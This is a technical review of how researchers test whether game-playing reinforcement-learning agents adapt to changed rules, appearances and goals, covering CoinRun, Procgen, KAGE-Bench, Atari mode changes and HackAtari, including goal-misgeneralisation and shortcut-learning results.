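# Testing whether game-playing AI agents adapt to new rules and dynamics

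## What can change when an agent meets a new environment

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses moves in it. For many years, researchers mostly tested agents in the same game the agents had trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticised this practice in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Agents trained and tested this way, on benchmarks such as the Atari games, often failed when a tester changed the game slightly or started it from a different random seed. A high score in a familiar game therefore doesn't show how much the agent has learned about how the game works. To find out, tests of adaptation change something in the game and measure the effect on the score. What these tests can reveal depends on what their designers change and what the agent is allowed to learn afterwards.

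### Games as decision processes

Many game-playing agents learn through trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the current situation into an action or probabilities over actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

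The standard description of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues it has five parts, (*S*, *A*, *R*, *T*, *p*):

- *S* is the set of states the game can be in, and *A* is the set of actions.
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the transition function. It gives the probability that the next state is *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for that step.
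- *p*(*s₀*) is the probability of each starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition function describes the game's dynamics, such as what the actions do, how objects move and what happens when they touch. The agent's task is to maximise its return, which is the total reward over an episode (one full play of the game). If the agent cannot see the whole state, as in a card game with concealed hands, the description also needs an observation function that maps each state to what the agent sees. An MDP with this addition is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

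A single MDP describes one game, so we need a family of MDPs to describe new environments. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a family whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden, unchanging parameter called the context. Its example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, so the site must work out what kind of visitor it has while serving them. Kirk and colleagues use a broader version in which the context can also set the starting state and the observation function, and the agent may or may not see it. The context never changes within an episode. In a game, it might be the random seed that generates a level, or a list of settings such as gravity and friction. A test designer picks some contexts for training and others for testing. A held-out environment is one whose context the designer kept out of the agent's training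 and development.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose that in a game, the player moves around a grid, one cell per key press. Walking into a brown crate slides it two cells, and the player scores a point whenever a crate drops into a hatch. A designer could alter this game in four different ways.

- A surface change alters how the game looks or is laid out. The crates turn green and the walls stand elsewhere, but a push does exactly what it did before.
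- A parameter change alters a quantity inside a known rule. Crates now slide four cells.
- A structural change alters the rules themselves. The hatch now stays shut unless another crate is resting on a switch, an object the game did not previously contain.
- A goal change alters what counts as success. Crates and hatch behave as before, but the player scores by lining the crates up along a wall.

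In a decision process, a surface change affects the observation function or the starting state, and a goal change affects the reward function *R*. Parameter and structural changes both affect the transition function *T*. Kirk and colleagues draw a different distinction, between factors whose values have an order and factors whose values are unordered alternatives. Slide length has an order, so an agent that has seen crates slide one, two and three cells could extrapolate to four. An agent that has only played games without switches has no similar trend to extend to a game with them. Kirk and colleagues expect generalisation to unseen values to be hardest for unordered factors.

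The boundaries between these kinds of change are not always clear. Setting the slide length to zero is formally a parameter change, but it turns every crate into a wall, so the player needs a new plan. A change of layout alone can also make a level much harder. The label describes what the designer changed and doesn't measure how much the player has to relearn.

Tests have covered these changes unevenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state (for example, the layout), 29 varied the observations, and only 19 varied the dynamics. Just one varied the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that changing a game's appearance or rearranging its objects takes less work than building a simulator whose rules can vary. As a result, much of the older evidence about "generalisation" concerns surface changes.

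Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, collected evidence that an agent that tolerates one kind of change often does not tolerate others. Some of it comes from published results on simulated robot-hand tasks. A method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training and 60% under the hardest colour changes, but only 16% when the camera moved a lot. Another method, VRL3, fell from about 90% to zero under even the easy colour changes, but only to 61% under the easy camera changes. Colour and camera changes are both surface changes in the sense used here, so robustness does not carry over reliably even within that category.

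Wibowo and colleagues also ran an experiment on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They trained three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 250 episodes, then changed one component of the environment and continued training for another 150. When the previously stationary obstacles began to move one cell per step, DQN recovered nearly all of its earlier performance, while PPO's performance fell more than under any other change. When they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction, DQN's performance dropped sharply and PPO's barely declined. The experiment used one small environment with five runs per condition, so the results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better in general, but they show that the ranking of algorithms under one change can reverse under another.

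Dynamics change when the rule governing them is replaced, not simply when objects move. If the obstacles in this experiment had moved by the same rule from the start, the scene would still have differed at every step, but the transition function would have stayed the same. The rule may be replaced between training and testing or in the middle of play. In the second case, the agent must also notice that its earlier experience is out of date.

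### What "zero-shot" allows

A test must also specify what the agent may learn in the new environment. Researchers usually call the strictest condition "zero-shot", but they use the term in two senses. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the "shots" to image classification, where a few-shot learner must recognise a new class from a few examples. In a game, the natural counterpart of an example is an episode, so zero-shot means no practice episodes. But it is unclear whether the agent may learn from the test episode.

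Under the looser meaning of "zero-shot", an agent may adapt during the test episode. Kirk and colleagues forbid training in the test environments and collecting data from them in advance, but they explicitly allow a policy with memory to adapt within the single episode on which it is scored. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses the phrase "zero practice shots" for the same rule, under which the agent must deal with the change during its first deployment episode. In practice, the agent's weights usually stay frozen while it adapts as best it can to what it observes.

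The stricter meaning also rules out interaction, so the agent must behave correctly from the first move. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) describe a setting close to this in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives a new reward function and must immediately produce a good policy for it, with no fine-tuning, no planning and no "substantial computation". They concede that nobody has fixed how much computation is substantial. As a reference point, they suggest a method for which the computation needed to produce a policy does not grow with the number of behaviours it has stored. On this definition, an agent that plans ahead with a world model (an internal or written account of how the environment works) does not count as zero-shot, though Kirk and colleagues would allow it.

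A second difference, probably the bigger one for games, is whether the goal or the dynamics change. A claim of "zero-shot transfer" could refer to either. Di Ventura and colleagues vary only the reward and hold the dynamics fixed, so success in their setting means adapting to new goals. Jeen illustrates the difference with a thermostat controller trained to hold a house at 22°C. Holding the same house at 18°C is a new goal, while holding an office block at 22°C requires the controller to handle new physics.

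An agent adapts in context when it improves during play by using its memory, without changing its weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on the history of their own actions and observations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines this kind of adaptation by how new evidence reaches the policy, which is through its input or hidden state rather than through gradient updates. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) separately identifies adaptation stored in an external artifact that the system keeps. For a game-playing agent, that could be a file of notes about what each key does.

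In-context adaptation can satisfy the looser zero-shot rule if it happens within the first episode, but it often takes longer. An early method, RL², feeds a recurrent network the history of several episodes, and Jeen points out that in-context methods usually need many episodes to learn a new task. Such results count as few-shot adaptation, which means improvement after a small, stated number of trials or a small amount of further training. Retraining lets the weights change over as much new experience as the experimenter supplies. It can show that an algorithm can learn the new game, but to show that knowledge of the old game helped, the experimenter must also compare the agent with one that learned the new game from scratch.

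### A corridor with reversed controls

An agent can't detect some changes until it acts. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. After the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera shows a mirror image. In both situations, the camera image shows the agent on the left 70% of the time, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking, but its first movement might reveal the difference.

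An even simpler case shows why memory is useful. An agent stands in a corridor, three cells to the left of a goal, with room to move on both sides. It can press left or right, and it can see its exact position. The controls are equally likely to be normal or reversed, and nothing on the screen shows which.

A policy that always presses right reaches the goal in three steps if the controls are normal. If they are reversed, it moves away from the goal and never reaches it. No rule that assigns one key to each position can succeed in both cases, because the agent has to press right in each of the three cells before the goal when the controls are normal and left in those same cells when they are reversed.

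An agent with memory presses right and checks which way it moved. If it moved right, it presses right twice more and finishes in three steps. If it moved left, it is now four cells from the goal and has learned that the controls are reversed, so it presses left four times and finishes in five. The average is (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 steps. An agent that knew the controls beforehand would need three in either case. Not knowing the controls therefore adds one step on average, because it adds two steps when the controls are reversed (one in the wrong direction and one back) and none when they are normal.

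An agent that chooses each press by coin toss does better than one that follows a fixed rule, but much worse than one that uses memory. It will eventually reach the goal under both sets of controls. If there are three free cells to the left of its start, and bumping into the end wall leaves it where it is, it takes 30 steps on average.

Trying a key to find out what it does is low-risk only if the agent can undo a mistake. If there is a pit in the cell immediately to the left of the start, the first press either moves the agent towards the goal or kills it, with equal probability, whichever key it chooses. Memory doesn't help here because the agent can learn what the keys do only by making a press that might kill it.

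### Unknown rules as hidden information

In the corridor, the agent sees the complete position at every step, so the game would be an ordinary MDP if the agent knew the controls. But it doesn't know them, and the screen doesn't show them. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this observation. After limited training, a set of possible environments is consistent with what the agent has experienced, so when it faces a new one, it doesn't know which environment it is in. The paper calls this problem the epistemic POMDP because the information is hidden by the agent's lack of knowledge, not by anything in the game.

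The construction starts from a prior probability distribution over MDPs, which training data *D* updates to a posterior, P(*M* | *D*). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP uses a single MDP, drawn at random from the posterior. The agent observes the state *s* but never the identity of *M*. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true environment comes from the prior, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for this problem is therefore the best policy for generalisation. As in the corridor, that policy generally needs memory, and if memory is unavailable the best policy is generally random to some degree.

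Standard training looks for the policy that does best in the training environments, where the agent can learn the answers, rather than one that adapts to new environments. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the agent guesses the category of a pictured item of clothing. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong one, the agent loses a point and sees the same image again. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 images learned to give one fixed answer per image. On an unfamiliar image, it either got the answer right at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. An agent that tried the categories from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong guess, did equally well in training and much better on new images. It knew no more about clothing than the DQN agent, but it used the feedback that a guess was wrong.

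The best behaviour under uncertainty can be suboptimal in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so looking through windows is never the best choice there. In a new zoo, if it misreads more than 5% of maps, looking is better. They also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the possible environments and still do worse than random play on average. For example, an action might earn 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and lose 200 in the rest. Always taking it loses about one point per step on average, and choosing at random between it and doing nothing loses half as much.

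An algorithm based on the theory trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with their combined policy. On unseen levels, it clearly outscored ordinary PPO in three of four procedurally generated games and matched it in the fourth. This supports the diagnosis, although new levels of a known game are a mild form of novelty.

The condition about the prior matters a lot for structural change. The corridor agent did well because it already considered it possible that the controls were reversed. An agent that had trained only on normal controls, and had no other source of the idea, might see itself move left and keep pressing right. It would have the evidence in memory but lack the hypothesis that explains it. Mathematics that assumes a suitable prior doesn't explain where an agent would get that hypothesis. It may come from training on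 many different rule sets or from broad general knowledge, or the agent may have to construct it on the spot.

### What to ask of a test

To assess a claim that an agent adapted to a new game, we need to know what the game was new relative to. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains in environments where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way, while a test with friction at 0.2 falls outside the training range. Both environments are held out, but the demands on the agent differ considerably. When a random seed determines everything about a level, even the designers may be unable to tell which kind of test they are running, and Kirk and colleagues count this against benchmarks that rely on seeds alone. The problem is worse for models trained on huge collections of text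 or video, because nobody can easily list which games the training data covered.

What an agent can learn during the test depends on how many episodes it has, whether its weights change, whether it keeps notes, and whether anyone tells it that the rules are different. It helps to measure the initial drop in performance separately from the recovery, because an agent that collapses and then recovers can have the same average as one that declines moderately and stays there, although only the first has adapted. Wibowo and colleagues compute the immediate impact of a change by subtracting the last performance measurement before it from the first one after it, which they take before the agent learns from the new conditions. They score recovery separately.

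The new task may also simply be harder. A common statistic, the generalisation gap, is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it. An agent that plays at random in both can have a gap of zero, and a large gap may only mean that the test levels were more difficult. If the corridor's goal moved from three cells away to ten, every agent would need more steps, even one that understood the game completely.

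To tell a failure to adapt from a harder task, designers can compare the agent's score with other scores on the new task. An agent trained directly on the new version shows what score is attainable, and people who have never seen the game show what a newcomer can manage. Designers can also choose a rule change that makes the game easier, so that extra difficulty cannot explain a fall in the score. The choice of comparison matters. In the corridor with the pit, an agent that knows the controls always succeeds, while the best possible agent that does not know them succeeds half the time. If a test reported only the informed agent's score for comparison, a newcomer's 50% success rate would look like a failure to adapt, even though no newcomer could do better.

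## New levels and new appearances under the same rules: CoinRun, Procgen and KAGE-Bench

An agent that has memorised its training levels will fail on new levels of the same game, so new levels are an obvious first test. Testing this way takes thousands of levels, too many to draw by hand, so researchers write programs to generate them. These tests mostly change surface features such as walls, obstacles and pictures.

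### CoinRun: how many levels are enough

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A random seed determines each level, so the seed is the context in the contextual MDP. The program draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which influences the number and size of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

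Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested the agents on unseen levels without further training. The agents had no memory, so they couldn't adapt during the test episode either. With the better of two networks, a design called IMPALA, they solved these shares of the levels:

| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, unseen levels | Generalisation gap |
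|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 points |

An agent trained on 500 levels solved nearly all of them but failed one in five new levels. In a maze game by the same team, the gap in success between training levels and new ones was still about 12 points with 16,000 training levels, and closed only at around 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues write that people, by contrast, move to new levels easily, but they did not test any human players.

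Their results support Kirk and colleagues' warning against relying on the gap. When trained on 16,000 levels, the weaker network had a much smaller gap than the IMPALA network trained on 2,000 levels (1.7 points against 6.9), but it solved fewer unseen levels (87.6% against 90.9%).

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of them on agents trained on 500 levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network, covered random patches of the picture with colour, and rescaled the network's internal signals. Each improved generalisation, but combining three of them helped only slightly more than using one, perhaps because they all address similar causes. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of these, possibly because random moves take it off the paths it has memorised.

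### Procgen: what to compare a gap with

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. The game generators vary backgrounds and object images as well as layouts. They recommend training on 500 levels for the standard test, or on 200 levels at an easier setting. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. Larger networks did better on unseen levels.

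They also imitated the usual way of training on Atari games by giving agents a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

The gap between training and test scores can be misleading, as it is in the Procgen game Heist. The player searches a maze for coloured keys, opens the matching locks and takes a gem worth 10 points. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The agents averaged 6.94 points on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, where a player choosing actions at random scored 3.15. They therefore had no measurable skill on the unseen levels, although their two scores alone suggest that they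 kept a bit less than half of their skill.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Heist and Maze as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, where most earlier methods had barely beaten random play. However, an agent that takes exploratory actions at test time scored 7.4 points on unseen Heist levels, compared with 2.4 for ordinary PPO (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, 2023).

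A score also depends on how the tester turns a policy's probabilities into actions. Keshari tested this in Miner, where the player digs for diamonds among falling boulders, using agents trained for only 8 million steps. When the agents drew each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, they scored 5.93 on unseen levels. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. One plausible reason is that an agent without randomness can repeat a failing move forever, like the fixed-rule player in the corridor with reversed controls.

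Random play is a weak baseline. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that could not see the screen, and in Procgen's version of CoinRun these agents still averaged about 5 points out of 10, so they reached the coin in about half of the levels.

### The moved coin

An agent that can't see can do this well because the coin is at the far right of every standard CoinRun level, in both training and testing. An agent could score perfectly on unseen levels by getting to the right-hand end, without having learned that the coin matters.

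Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a repetition in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent used to estimate how often a player gets the coin merely in passing.

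Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the dynamics, and goals to the reward function. The agents could still handle jumps and enemies in the new levels, so what they had learned about the dynamics still worked. The true reward hadn't changed either, since the coin was still worth 10 points. Moving the coin altered only the starting state, which makes this a surface change. It showed that the agents had learned a shortcut, going right, which had led to the reward in every training level but had no necessary connection with it.

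To find out what the agents were pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. Agents that reached the wall ran through it in all 114 trials, so they were trying to move right, not to reach the wall.

More levels of the same kind could not have fixed this, because the coin would have been at the right-hand end of them all. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to go after coins anywhere.

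The share of unusual levels that agents need in training varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in one corner. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Training that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score lowered this threshold to 1% or less. In a more complex game with keys and chests, though, one version of that method did worse than ordinary training.

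### KAGE-Bench: one visual change at a time

Procgen's generators change layouts, backgrounds and objects together, so a low score on unseen levels doesn't show which change caused it. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) isolated the visual causes by building a platform game with 93 settings and using it to make 34 pairs of training and test versions. The two versions in each pair differ in only one aspect of appearance and have identical transition and reward functions.

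They also proved what this design guarantees. Let *ξ* stand for the visual settings. The game shows state *s* as picture *o* with probability *O_ξ*(*o* | *s*), and the agent, which sees only the picture, takes action *a* with probability *π*(*a* | *o*). Its effective behaviour in state *s* is the average over the possible pictures:

*π_ξ*(*a* | *s*) = Σ_*o* *π*(*a* | *o*) *O_ξ*(*o* | *s*)

The agent's expected return is exactly that of a player who follows *π_ξ* and sees the state directly. For example, an agent at the edge of a pit might jump 95% of the time against a black background and 20% of the time against a purple one. The pit and the jump are the same in both cases, so the whole loss in score comes from how the agent reacts to purple. The proof applies to agents that react only to the current picture.

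The baseline is a PPO agent that sees a single frame and has no memory. Cherepanov and colleagues trained it ten times per pair, for 25 million steps each time. It succeeds if it covers 490 units of distance within 500 steps. For each run, they recorded the best success rate at any point in training, separately for the two versions, so the test figures are somewhat inflated.

| Suite | What changes | Pairs | Success, training version | Success, test version |
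|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Processing of the whole picture, such as brightness, hue or noise | 9 | 83% | 11% |
| Effects | Lights in the scene | 3 | 82% | 16% |
| Layout | Colour of the platforms (not their position) | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Background | Colour or image behind the level | 10 | 90% | 42% |
| Distractors | Extra characters and shapes with no effect on play | 6 | 81% | 56% |
| Agent | Look of the player's character | 5 | 76% | 60% |

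The pairs behind these averages differed widely. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees cut success from 86% to 1%, and replacing a black background with a purple one cut it from 90% to 7%. Yet agents trained with three background images did just as well with a new one (77% and 78%). Adding other characters of 27 designs made no difference (80% in both versions), but adding seven shapes identical to the agent's own cut success from 75% to 6%, presumably because the agent could no longer tell which shape it was controlling.

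The strict success criterion makes some of these collapses look worse than they are. The best possible run covers about 500 units, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed all colour from the picture, success fell from 100% to 2%, but the average distance fell only from 499 to 436 units. This means the agents could still play, but with delays. The failure was much more serious when visual noise replaced a black background, with distance falling from 456 to 124 units.

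A player that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump together succeeds 59% of the time, although penalties for jumping leave it with a poor return. The trained agents' average success rate in the test version was lower than this in five of the six suites, though only slightly for distractors. The unfamiliar pictures therefore triggered wrong actions, as well as depriving the agents of information.

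Covering random patches of the picture with colour during training, which had helped in CoinRun, raised success on seven of the eight hardest pairs. Success rose from 6% to 34% with the seven identical shapes, but reached only 3% with shifted hues. It fell from 32% to 4% when the platforms turned from cyan to red.

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, deliberately mixing severe and mild failures, and they caution that other agents may fail elsewhere. The order of the suites therefore shouldn't be taken as a general ranking of visual difficulty.

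### What a score under fixed rules can establish

Procgen's unseen levels have "the same underlying mechanics" as the training levels, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) puts it. A good score on them is evidence that the agent can use familiar mechanics in new arrangements. That is an achievement in Heist, where the agent has to find its way through a maze it has never seen. But the agent met keys and locks throughout its training, so the score is very weak evidence of whether it could work out what an unfamiliar object does. BossFight is a partial exception because its generator also varies the boss's health and the number of rounds, though the training and test levels draw these parameters from the same range.

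A bad score is even harder to interpret, because a change in appearance alone can cause it. KAGE-Bench demonstrates this, and colour changes in Atari games also suggest it. If a designer tests new rules by adding a new type of object to a game and the agent fails, the cause may be the object's effect or its presence on the screen. To tell these apart, the designer needs a control version in which the object appears but does nothing.

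The opposite experiment keeps the appearance and changes the rules, so unfamiliar colours could not explain a failure. Cherepanov and colleagues' game would allow it, because the file that sets its colours also sets gravity, friction and jump force. But their baseline agent would be poorly suited to testing adaptation, because it has no memory and so could not adjust its jumps to stronger gravity during play.

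## Altered Atari games: from Breakout variants to HackAtari

Standard learning algorithms beat people at many Atari games, so these games are useful for finding agents that play well for the wrong reasons. The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, and most researchers run them in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. Some altered versions change only the layout or the colours, much as Procgen does. Others change how objects behave, and the most informative of these make the game easier.

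### Breakout with a moved paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on ordinary Breakout and tested them, without further training, on rearranged versions:

- Offset paddle: the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- Middle wall: a wall stands in the middle of the screen, so the player has to aim around it.
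- Random target: a hit destroys a whole group of bricks, which then reappears somewhere else.
- Juggling: there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air.

They compared two kinds of agent. A3C, a standard deep learning method at the time, learns a policy. A Schema Network learns a world model and plans with it. (It has no connection with Schema, a 2026 harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.) The model consists of small rules of cause and effect, the schemas. Each one predicts that an object will have a certain property at the next step if certain conditions hold now, which can include the agent's action. The prediction for a property *s′* combines all the relevant schemas:

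*s′* = φ₁ OR φ₂ OR … OR φₖ OR Λ

Here each φ is true if all the conditions of that schema hold, and Λ is true if the object stays where it was. A schema applies to any suitable objects anywhere on the screen, so a bouncing rule learned in one place also works in another. To choose its actions, the system picks the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the schemas to find moves that lead to it.

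| Version | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.33 points on standard Breakout, so neither the moved paddle nor the wall lowered its score much. But it relied on a separate system to supply the objects. When A3C received the same information, it did better with the moved paddle and in juggling, but no better in the other two versions. The table has no A3C score for standard Breakout, so we can't tell how far its score fell. A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari experiments used.

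In another test, a brick's colour determined whether hitting it earned or lost a point. The training levels mixed the colours at random, while the test level put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 points, compared with 1.55 for A3C with objects and −3.80 without them. This suggests the Schema Network had learned which colours caused which reward.

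Kansky and colleagues say that all their versions share the same dynamics. Most are therefore surface changes, although bricks that reappear are arguably a new rule. The Schema Network succeeded because its world model was still correct, so it never had to notice a changed rule and revise the model. Kansky and colleagues also say that people have no trouble with these versions, but they report no human scores.

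### The games' own modes

Many Atari games have several built-in modes and difficulty settings. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used them as tests because the original designers had added them to entertain people, long before the games were used to test AI agents. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of each of four games and tested it in other modes with its weights frozen. For comparison, they trained new agents for 50 million frames in each of those other modes.

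| Game and change | Trained in default mode | Trained in the test mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders: shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens stay hidden until hit | 179 | 518 |
| Breakout: bricks stay hidden until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Hero: the game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |

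In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the other side. The DQN agent trained in the default mode scored 31.4 there and about half that when cars varied their speed. An agent trained with the variable-speed cars scored 29.9, so greater difficulty explains very little of the loss. The mode with more and faster vehicles is harder, since even agents trained in it did badly. But the agent trained in the default mode scored only 0.2 there, while repeating the single best action scores 5.0.

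Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training in the default mode. The agents' scores in the busier modes first rose and then fell as training continued. Regularisation helped somewhat, as it had in CoinRun, raising the score with variable-speed cars from 15.8 to 20.6.

Training in the default mode sometimes helped agents learn a new one. In Freeway's busier mode, agents that had learned the default mode with regularisation scored only 5.8 points while frozen, but reached 25.4 after training there for 50 million frames. New agents reached only 7.5 after 100 million frames. The earlier training had therefore left something useful in the weights, perhaps just a habit of walking up the road, which leads an agent to its first rewards sooner. In another Hero mode, however, the retrained agents scored 211, while agents that started from scratch scored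 326.

### Pong with a lazy opponent

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) wanted to rule out difficulty as an explanation. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. Most of the variations are meant to be no harder than the original game.

The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes them through the console's memory. A running game stores values such as positions, speeds and colours in memory cells. HackAtari overwrites the relevant cells during play, and the unmodified game program continues with the new values. This works only for things that the game keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) points out that HackAtari can stop the monkeys in the game Kangaroo from appearing but can't move the ladders. Memory editing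 mostly removes or freezes parts of a game, and is much less suited to adding new mechanics.

The clearest example is a version of Pong, a table-tennis game, with a "lazy enemy". It exposes a shortcut that agents acquire as follows:

1. In ordinary Pong, the computer moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.
2. The height of that paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball.
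3. A network that looks at the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is can make the same moves, and earn the same reward, as one that looks at the ball. Training gives it no reason to prefer the ball.
4. In the lazy version, HackAtari checks the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, it overwrites the opponent's height with the previous value, so the opponent stands still.
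5. The ball still moves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where it is. An agent that relied on the paddle now goes to the wrong place.

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Against the lazy opponent, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. IMPALA, here the name of both a training method and the network design it introduced, fell only from 9 to 6. Human newcomers lost badly in both versions, scoring −15 in the original and −12 against the lazy opponent.

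Blüml and colleagues compare such scores with a measure of performance change. Let *M* be a player's score and *R* the score of random play:

change = [(*M*_new − *R*_new) − (*M*_old − *R*_old)] / |*M*_old − *R*_old|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over random play falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 85%. IMPALA's margin falls by 10%, and the human newcomers' rises by 55%. These percentages compare each player only with itself, so they don't show who plays best.

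The shortcut would be hard to discover by looking inside the network. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a decision, pick out the ball and both paddles in Pong, as one would hope. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such maps can't establish by themselves which features a policy uses, so they combine them with tests of behaviour.

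The lazy opponent is formally a structural change because it alters a rule that governs one of the objects, but the player's task stays the same. The failure shows that the agents had learned to depend on the wrong object. It provides little evidence about whether they could learn a new mechanic.

### Easier games, worse scores

Blüml and colleagues looked for changes that would not lower people's scores, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway or removing the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo.

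They tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on one original game. The test covered 32 variations of 17 games, according to the appendix (the main text also gives 30). The agents could not train on any of the variations.

The human comparison used 15 games with one variation each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the analysis includes 128 of them after exclusions for technical problems or because participants had stopped playing actively. The main text gives 134 at one point.

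People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost more overall.

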